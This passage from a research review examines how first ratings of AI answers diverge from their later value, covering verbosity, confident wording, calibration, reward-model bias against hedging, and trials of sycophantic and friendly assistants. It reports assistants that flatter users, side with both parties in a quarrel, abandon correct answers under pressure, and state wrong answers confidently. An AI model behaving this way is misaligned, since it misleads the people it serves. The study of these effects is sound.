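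Other evidence is less favourable to voters. In Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis of formatting alone, bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds in longer conversations. Voters may have relied on it less once they had seen more of each model's work, although people who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people to judge answers with deliberate flaws. Raters favoured answers with factual errors over those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A short answer can leave out something important, but an error about deposit law could harm the tenant more and is harder to notice.

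A direct test would randomly assign people to a longer or shorter version of the same advice, ask for a first rating, and then measure what they understood, how long they took and whether they completed the task.

Feature fatigue could affect the result, since the tenant has to read through a page and a half that an arena voter can skim. If tenants with the longer version rated it higher but were less likely to look for the inventory, they would have overrated the longer version. If they were more likely to find the inventory and file the right claim, their first rating could be correct even if the reading annoyed them.

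## Reading experiments: confident wording and readers' trust

Confident wording is easier to test than length because researchers can use questions with known answers, vary how sure the replies sound, and compare readers' trust with the share of replies that are correct. Correctness is only part of an answer's later value, but a tenant who acts on a false statement about deposit law will probably regret it.

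### Calibration in ten questions

A reader's trust is well calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the answers to which the reader gives a 70% chance, about 70% should be correct. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant ten questions about housing law and estimates the chance that each answer is right:

| Wording | Answers | Right answers | Tenant's trust in each |
|---|---|---|---|
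| "I'm sure" | 8 | 5 | 90% |
| "I'm not sure" | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The tenant's average trust is 82%, so they expect about eight right answers, but they get six. A common measure, expected calibration error, takes the gap between trust and accuracy in each row and weights it by that row's share of the answers:

0.8 × |0.90 − 0.625| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.22

The tenant could reduce this error to zero by giving every answer a 60% chance of being right, but would then not know which ones to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They often use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more trust than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The tenant trusts the right answer more in 5 pairs, the wrong one more in 3, and both equally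 in 16. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (5 + 8) / 24 = 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### What models know and what readers think they know

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, but users normally see only the words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these probabilities with how much people trusted the answers after reading the models' explanations. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now well out of date.

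In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They generally overestimated it. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did (AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, against 0.75 to 0.78). The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

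Readers may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers used to better answers might reasonably have expected more. But that would not explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual probability. Readers' trust rose with each increase in stated confidence and with the length of the explanation. However, long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

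Steyvers and colleagues then selected the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low-probability answer. In these cases readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before. Most readers knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, readers agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

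*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar result, in which numerical confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when the reader can do something about it, such as checking it elsewhere.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

Confident wording may also affect how carefully people look for mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers and another marked their errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

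The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every kind of answer, but missed more in the assertive ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

Quality ratings had a 0.68 correlation with how assertive an answer seemed, but this may not be due to tone alone, because the instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously also changed the content of the answers. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe when instructed to be authoritative. When instructed to be cautious, it wrote that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin, so a rater had good reason to prefer the recipe. The cautious instruction also raised the share of outright refusals from 3.5% to 24%,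 though Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison of errors.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) kept the content much more constant. They gave each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario. Some explanations skipped an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers changed the tone by swapping in words such as "might" or "definitely".

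| Tone | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Readers of confident explanations reported fewer errors, but the small differences in agreement and trust could be due to chance. The error-reporting percentages appear to include explanations without any error, in which 15.5% of readers still reported one. Part of the effect could be a general reluctance to object to a confident text. Still, the effect was largest for skipped steps, which were already the hardest errors to notice. Answer A in the deposit case has this kind of error because it never mentions the inventory.

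If this result also holds for advice, confident wording could reduce the later value of an answer without raising its first rating. A developer who checked only whether confident answers were rated higher would miss the problem.

A more recent experiment found a much larger effect. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI system had put a puzzle piece in the right place. They accepted 78.3% of its wrong moves when its message was generic, 57.1% when the message described the move, and 36.4% when it also hedged. They were also better at telling right moves from wrong ones with the hedged message than with the generic one. Some of the improvement evidently came from the added detail rather than the hedging. When hedging was based on the system's own measure of uncertainty, people accepted 50.2% of the wrong moves.

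### Relying on "I'm sure"

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how people respond to such wording. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants could rely on the answer or choose to look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers with confident openings and nearly 90% of those with plain openings, such as "The answer is", but chose to look up about 90% of those with hedged openings. An assistant can therefore seem certain just by not expressing doubt.

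The researchers then had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of a game in which they saw complete answers and received feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When right answers were always worded confidently and wrong ones were always hedged, players made the right decision 97% of the time.

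In another group, the assistant gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, although the wording was by then completely reliable. A third group saw five right answers with hedges. Its players made the right decision only 66% of the time at first, but later reached 98%. In this game, confident errors therefore had the more lasting effect on players' decisions, while needless hedging did more harm in the short term. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to filter out careless ones.

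The models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 were wrong in 47% of the answers they worded confidently. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted newer models to answer exam questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of its confidently worded answers across five languages, with rates of 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. The overall rates for two Llama 3.1 models were 39% and 49%.

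Rathi and colleagues repeated the reliance experiment with bilingual people, who also relied heavily on confident answers. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but these readers were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge more often in ordinary conversation.

Readers' reactions to "I'm sure" probably change more slowly than models' error rates. For a current assistant, the important measure is how often it is wrong without showing doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Some questions left out a detail that the model needed. When models answered these questions anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption about the missing detail or pointed out that it was missing.

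### From the rater to the model

RLHF is one possible explanation for the missing hedges. Raters give lower scores to answers that say "I am not sure", the reward model learns to predict those scores, and training then makes the assistant hedge less. Researchers have tested each step, but mostly in separate experiments.

Reasonable evidence suggests that raters dislike hedging, although the effect looks small. In datasets of human preferences, Zhou and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of strong certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt rather than liked certainty. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found a somewhat different pattern in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured confident statements (a strength of 0.10) and disfavoured admissions of uncertainty or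 limitations (−0.05). For comparison, factual correctness scored 0.11, and ending with a follow-up question, as answer B does, scored −0.03.

Reward models can penalize hedging much more strongly than people do. Zhou and colleagues had one score the openings of possible answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would give the plain one a 99.7% chance of being preferred. In the human data, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the reward model scored openings without answers, but it suggests that a reward model can exaggerate a mild human preference.

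*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested whether confidence itself affected reward models' ratings by adding a high or low confidence score to the end of identical answers. The models rated the high-confidence version higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the problem persists in newer reward models. They tested five, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They argue that a capable reward model should put answers in this order, from best to worst:

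1. right and direct
2. right but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer made the models 22.6% less accurate, on average, at picking it over a wrong one. Fein and colleagues identified the pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This reduced the bias without lowering average accuracy on a general test of reward models. Afterwards, the models tended to prefer direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on those they could not.

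Training data can also teach a reward model to prefer hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model on pairs where the preferred answer was politer and contained 37% more hedges. The correlation between the model's preferences and the amount of hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so the study did not isolate the effect of hedging. But it suggests that how a reward model scores expressions of doubt depends on the examples it is trained on.

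*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several ways of rewarding small models for their answers and stated confidence. Models were generally more overconfident when the reward scheme penalised overconfidence less. Some of the better schemes used the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. The experiment shows that rewards can change how sure a model sounds, but the rewards did not come from human raters.

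Zhou and colleagues have more direct evidence about RLHF. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the original models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. But the versions also differed in other ways, and none of these studies traced a set of raters' votes through training to a finished assistant.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Once a model has written an answer, it may produce whatever explanation best fits that answer, and such an explanation will sound confident. If so, changing the votes would solve only part of the problem.

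### When confidence helps

Raters who mark down hedged answers may often be right to do so. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a rater who knew nothing about the subject would do better by picking the unhedged answer. However, hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56.

Hedging also makes more work for readers. Someone who looks up every answer that sounds doubtful loses much of the benefit of asking an assistant, and someone who ignores a correct answer because it sounds doubtful would have been better off if it had sounded sure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 304 people judged factual claims before and after reading an AI answer. The AI was always right, and the average share of correct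 judgments rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. But people were more likely to move away from the AI's position when the AI expressed low confidence, sometimes because they misunderstood what that position was.

Detailed answers in a neutral tone, with neither hedges nor phrases like "without a doubt", changed beliefs the most. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than either very low or excessive confidence. Expressing uncertainty honestly may therefore lower ratings less than developers fear.

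*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less confident in the AI's answer and less willing to act on it, but made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act. First-person hedging may therefore lower an answer's first ratings while raising its later value.

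In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), all the participants thought it was important to know how confident a chatbot was, and some used its confidence to decide what to verify. But they disagreed about what confidence meant. One, for example, thought that a very confident chatbot must have double-checked its answer.

A general warning is a poor substitute for identifying the doubtful part of an answer. Because it applies equally to every answer, it can't help the tenant see that the doubtful part is the inventory. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), risk warnings reduced people's trust in AI health information but had no significant effect on how confident they felt about deciding when to use it. More specific information may help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw various kinds of uncertainty information were more confident when the model was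 right than when it was wrong, although this does not prove that the information caused the difference.

### Testing value after use

Most of these experiments measure only trust or an immediate decision, not later outcomes. Chat logs would not fill this gap because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they contain little information about people's beliefs and later decisions.

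A randomised test like the one for length could fill the gap by comparing confident and hedged versions of the same advice. The advice should be wrong about as often as it is in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues used only correct answers to factual claims, which favours whatever persuades people. In Zhou and colleagues' game, half the answers were wrong, which favours caution.

The deposit case shows what such a test might find. Suppose both versions advise refusing the £400 offer, but one says "You will win" and the other "You will probably win, but check for a signed inventory". Six in ten tenants have no signed inventory and would win £900. The rest would lose and pay the £60 fee. The average results, with invented numbers, are:

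| What the tenant does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Refuses without checking | 0.6 × 900 − 0.4 × 60 = £516 |
| Checks, then refuses or accepts | 0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 400 = £700 |
| Accepts without checking | £400 |

If 90% of the confident version's readers refuse without checking and 10% check, they get £534 on average. If 40% of the hedged version's readers refuse without checking, 40% check and 20% accept the offer, they get £566 on average. The confident version would then be worth £32 less, even if readers gave it a higher first rating. But if the hedge discouraged readers from checking, so that only 20% checked and 40% accepted, they would get £506 on average and the confident version would be better.

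Accuracy matters just as much. If nine in ten tenants would win, and people behaved as in the first case, the confident version would be worth £809 and the hedged one £742, so it would be correct to prefer the confident version.

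## Randomised conversations: agreeable tone, approval and later effects

Researchers can test whether trust in a confident answer is justified by checking the answer against the facts. Agreeable answers are harder to test because they often concern questions with no settled answer, such as whether someone was right to skip a sister's wedding. Experimenters instead randomly assign people to a more or less agreeable assistant, then compare how they rate it with what they do, believe or feel afterwards. These trials last from a few minutes to four weeks.

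### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel, such as one about excluding somebody, and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot defended what the person had done and the other criticised it.

People who talked to the agreeing version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

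In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person whom readers of a Reddit forum had voted in the wrong in one of four disputes. Some read a reply that agreed with the vote, and others read one that took the person's side, written by a version of GPT-4o that predated the flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The supportive reply again got higher quality ratings, by 9% in one experiment and 15% in the other, and had a larger effect on people's judgment of themselves (2.04 and 1.53 points). Participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the supportive one.

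Part of the 9% in the live chats may reflect fair ratings rather than error. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Someone who had behaved well therefore got bad advice and had good reason to rate the chatbot low. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

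The Reddit cases are better evidence that people can prefer the wrong answer, because the reply that contradicted the forum's independent verdict still got the higher rating. But there were only four cases, participants were imagining themselves in them, and a forum's vote can be wrong about a family dispute. In all three experiments, people gave their ratings and stated their intentions in one sitting, so nobody found out whether the apologies would have helped. The experiments show that agreement changes what people intend to do, but they don't measure how much people lose as a result.

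One of the experiments also varied who had supposedly written the reply. People rated the same words 0.64 points higher in quality when they believed a person had written them. The label made no detectable difference to how far the reply swayed them, so distrusting an adviser evidently does not protect people from its influence.

### How agreeable is the ordinary assistant?

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate and stay respectful. They instructed a second version to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth was the default model, with no special instructions about agreeing.

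On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. They also found it less respectful than any of the others, despite its instructions. Neither sycophantic version scored detectably higher than the default. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but it would probably have detected one as large as the objective version's loss.

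*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) also found, in an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, that people did not prefer greater sycophancy. The baseline assistant was about as sycophantic as other leading models.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues if ordinary assistants are already about as agreeable as most people want. Their agreeing chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so they compared a fairly typical assistant with a chatbot that condemned its users. If so, a developer who makes a typical assistant less sycophantic should expect lower first ratings, but one who makes it more sycophantic may gain nothing.

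Schwardmann also found that AI advice on average moved people away from the choice they had been leaning towards, which most experts in an accompanying survey had not expected. The assistant flattered people and offered more considerations on their side, but it also raised points they had not thought of, and these usually had more influence. Making the assistant more sycophantic weakened the effect. These results are compatible with the quarrel experiments, which compared two chatbots with each other rather than with no advice. Someone could become more open-minded after talking to an agreeable chatbot, but less so than after talking to a critical one.

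### Agreeing with a mistake

The harm from agreeing with a user is easier to measure when the user is wrong about something checkable. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, each with four deliberate mistakes. Every student used one chatbot for the first program and another for the second, for 10 to 15 minutes each. When a student suggested a wrong diagnosis, one chatbot tended to confirm it and the other tended to correct it. The two were similarly accurate when the student asked an open question that contained no mistaken belief.

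The researchers scored each repaired program from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (as good as a version with all four mistakes fixed). Students averaged 49% with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. Yet they rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 17 of the 24 students did not notice that one was more agreeable.

The students gave these ratings after acting on the advice, and could see performance figures for their program as they worked, so these are not quite first ratings. They noticed part of the difference, since they believed their program had improved more with the correcting chatbot, but they did not credit the chatbot for it. One student blamed the poor session with the agreeing chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

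Another student, by contrast, rated the correcting chatbot too low. The student told it that a program was not overfitting, which means learning its training examples too closely to work on new ones. The chatbot explained that the program was overfitting. The student still thought this was false and afterwards gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability. The mark stayed too low because the student never tried the suggested fix.

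With only 24 students, the study could have been too small to detect a modest difference in the ratings. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots behaved much alike when people just asked what was wrong. The agreeing chatbot may therefore do less damage to people who ask open questions. It also seemed to do less harm to beliefs about the task among students who used chatbots often.

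Naveed and Fain found no such drawback in an easier task. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and the final drafts did not differ detectably in quality between versions. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the plausible difference between the objective version and the default was −0.13 to +0.18 points.

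Users of the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about 9 for users of the default, so the objective version's criticism apparently led to more work without a better email. This weakens the idea that a less agreeable assistant is always worth more than its ratings suggest. But most adults can already write a passable complaint about headphones, so the task may have left little room for improvement. We also don't know how these writers would have rated their assistants, because the satisfaction scores came from people who discussed policy.

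### Warmth, validation and agreement on facts

"Agreeable" can mean several things. Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, divide sycophancy into three types, according to whether the assistant uncritically goes along with the user's facts, evaluations or feelings. They contrast all three with empathy, which involves grasping the other person's point of view. For interpreting the trials, it helps to separate warmth, validation and agreement on facts:

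- Warmth is a friendly manner. "What a stressful way to end a tenancy" is warm, and commits the assistant to nothing about the deposit.
- Validation is approval of what the person feels or has done, as in "You were right to refuse the landlord's offer".
- Agreement on facts is endorsement of a claim that somebody could check, as in "The landlord has no claim to the money".

An answer can easily sympathise with the user without taking their side. For example, an assistant could tell a tenant in a dispute, "What a stressful way to end a tenancy. The landlord may have a case, though, if you signed an inventory."

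In one of the Reddit experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested warmth separately from validation by writing each verdict in two styles, one machine-like and one like a close friend's. The friendly style had no significant effect on quality ratings, on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, whereas taking the person's side affected all three. Style did affect moral trust, the belief that the adviser is honest and means well. The friendly style raised it more when the reply disagreed with the person than when it agreed (a difference of 0.57 points). Friendliness may therefore help most when the assistant has to tell people something unwelcome.

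Validation and agreement on facts can also come apart. Before they recruited anyone, Naveed and Fain ran their four versions through several standard tests:

| Version | Validates the user | Accepts the user's assumptions | Clears both sides of one quarrel | Right after pressure to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 20.3% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
| Default | 78.4% | 50.5% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
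| Mildly sycophantic | 94.3% | 58.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94.3% | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

For the fourth column, the researchers described the same conflict once from each person's point of view and counted how often the model told both people that they were not at fault. For the last column, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question. All four versions did about equally well on general-knowledge questions when no user argued with them (53% to 54%).

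The two sycophantic versions validated users equally often, but the strong one abandoned correct answers far more readily. Users' ratings of the two did not detectably differ. People may therefore have been responding to the validation, and abandoning correct answers may not have raised the strong version's ratings. If so, a developer could make an assistant firmer about facts with little loss in ratings, as long as it stayed supportive. This evidence is indirect, though, because an assistant discussing the four-day week has few chances to abandon a correct answer in front of the user.

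It is also unclear why people disliked the objective version, because it was at once less validating, more willing to challenge assumptions and perhaps blunter. Naveed and Fain note that they cannot tell whether people minded the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it.

### Ratings over three and four weeks

In all of these trials, people rated an assistant after one or a few short sessions. People might tire of agreeable answers, in which case first ratings would overstate how much they will like them later. Two larger trials followed people for weeks and got different results.

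*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most had 12 conversations with an AI about personal matters, while a control group had none. A sycophantic version of the AI supported the user's views, a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a challenging one offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions about tone. The researchers chose topics where the person had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody, so that uncritical support could do harm.

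Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and were more willing to act on its advice. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral version. Their other ratings stayed level or fell slightly, with no sign of growing disenchantment.

Users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that they were less satisfied because they compared other people with the AI. Users felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, while the gap for the neutral AI was 0.56. This link is a correlation within the trial,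 so it is weaker evidence than the difference in satisfaction itself. That difference is small and comes from one of many outcomes, which the researchers had registered in advance as exploratory.

Session ratings would not have revealed this loss, however honestly people answered, because they measure how helpful a conversation seemed and not whether dinner with a friend later that week is slightly less enjoyable. If the effect is real, it reduces later value without changing either the first or later ratings of the answer.

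In the other trial, approval did fade. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of emotion, claims about its own experiences and signs of personal interest.

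The researchers varied the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity. Adding the whole vector (+1) produced the friendliest version that participants met, subtracting it (−1) made the model cold and formal, and a setting of 0 left the model unchanged. They also used settings of +0.5 and −0.5. Unlike an instruction, the vector was hard for users to override by asking the model to behave differently.

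After the first conversation, people rated the friendly settings 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly settings fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, or 3.2 and 3.6 points over the 19 later sessions. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people getting used to the colder model.

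The first ratings therefore exaggerated the difference between the versions but put them in the right order. The exaggeration could still matter. If the colder version had been slightly more accurate, for example, a developer might have decided that an 11-point lead outweighed the difference in accuracy but a 4-point lead did not.

In ratings of helpfulness, by contrast, the friendly settings led by an average of only 0.2 points, with a plausible range from −1.9 to +2.3, and this didn't change detectably over the month. People seem to have judged the friendly model's usefulness separately from how much they enjoyed it. Asking them whether an answer was helpful, rather than whether they liked it, would have removed most of the influence of friendliness from the start.

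People liked the model best at a friendliness setting of about +0.5, and less at +1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as a setting of 0.28. First ratings could therefore lead developers to make assistants somewhat friendlier, but the ratings would drop if assistants became too friendly.

People's desire to use the AI did not track how much they liked it. Even as the friendly settings became less engaging, their users became sadder each week about the conversations ending. By the end, they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship than users of the cold settings. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly setting instead of a cold one, one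 more would show this pattern. Return visits, or a stated wish to return, are therefore doubtful evidence that an assistant is becoming more valuable to its users. The month of conversations also did not measurably improve well-being.

### Why did only one advantage fade?

The difference in the number of conversations explains little. Approval might have begun to fall if Ibrahim's trial had run for another eight sessions, but a decline like the one in the British trial should have been visible by the end of the American trial. In the British trial, the gap closed by about 0.36 points per session, so at a steady rate it would have shrunk from 11 points to 7 by the twelfth conversation.

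The choice of outcome explains more of the difference between the trials. Kirk and colleagues saw the decline in ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked about helpfulness, mood and feeling understood. The AI's standing on helpfulness changed little in either trial. Ibrahim and colleagues might also have found some fatigue if they had asked whether the conversations were boring.

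Both trials asked about feeling understood, but their results conflict. In the American trial, the feeling grew over three weeks with the sycophantic AI. In the British trial, it fell by 1.7 points a week across all settings, and faster at the friendly ones, although these still scored much higher on average. The British measure also included feeling connected to the AI and believing that it was aware of one's thoughts, but this difference seems unlikely to explain the opposite trends.

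That leaves what the researchers varied:

| Trial | What differed between the assistants | What this leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Reddit cases | Verdict on the person's conduct and, in one experiment, friendly style | Little, because style and verdict varied separately |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Defending or condemning the person's conduct | Gain from support and loss from condemnation |
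| Bo and colleagues | Confirming or correcting wrong ideas about a program | Agreement and the accuracy of the advice |
| Naveed and Fain | Overall instructions to be objective or sycophantic | Warmth, validation and agreement on facts |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Support for the person's views, with the same tone | Validation and the content of the advice |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendliness, humour and personal disclosure | Warmth and sycophancy |

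The American trial varied validation and kept the tone the same, while the British one mainly varied warmth. It seems plausible that warmth wears off sooner. A model's jokes and stories about itself become familiar after a week or two, and a user may begin to find them false. Validation changes with whatever the user brings up that day, so it is less repetitive. A user might hear on Monday that they were right to cancel a dinner, and on Thursday that they were right to argue with their boss.

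This would also explain why the colder model gained ground in only one trial. The neutral AI in the American trial was not cold, so its users had no unfriendly manner to get used to. They may have missed being told they were right, and three weeks did not make up for that.

One difficulty with this explanation is that steering the Llama model towards friendliness also made it more sycophantic. Its scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of settings than participants used. The friendly settings presumably validated people more too, yet their appeal declined, though the decline might have been steeper without the extra agreement. It may also matter that half of the British participants debated government policy with a model that argued for a fixed side and so had less room to agree with them. But people who discussed their feelings also tired of the conversations.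 They started out more engaged than the policy group and lost that advantage over the month.

Memory is a less likely explanation. The American chatbots began each conversation afresh, whereas half of the British participants had a model that remembered earlier ones. But in the British trial, memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model. The two trials also used different models, countries and topics, any of which could matter. Only a trial that varied warmth and validation separately over several weeks could settle the question. So far, there is good evidence that people's approval of a friendly personality fades, but no good evidence that their approval of being told they are right does.

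### Is feeling understood part of an answer's value?

People who rate the agreeable assistant highly may be reporting a real benefit. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

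These people do not seem to have confused comfort with good advice. They had tried the alternatives and chose the version that offered something they wanted. The comfort was valuable in itself, like the kind reply after a father's funeral, and nothing that happened later changes that. It also wasn't a passing novelty, since the feeling of being understood grew over three weeks. A developer who trained it away because it had no further benefits would be depriving users of something valuable because of a narrower idea of usefulness.

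Other results weaken this case somewhat. The researchers asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. Emotional support mattered much less to them from an AI than from someone close to them (by 0.77 standard deviations), while practical advice mattered about equally from either. This isn't decisive, since people may come to like a kind of support they had not expected from a machine. But it suggests that many of them come to an AI for advice, and that comfort is partly a by-product.

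The value of feeling understood may also depend on whether the person really is understood. Suppose two sisters have fallen out over a wedding, and each asks the same assistant who is to blame. If it told each that she did nothing wrong, both might feel better, but they would probably value that comfort less if they later compared answers. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the strongly sycophantic version told both sides they had done nothing wrong in 63% of the quarrels, and even the default version did so in 25%. A person who values being understood would presumably not be content with an assistant that sides with whoever is using it.

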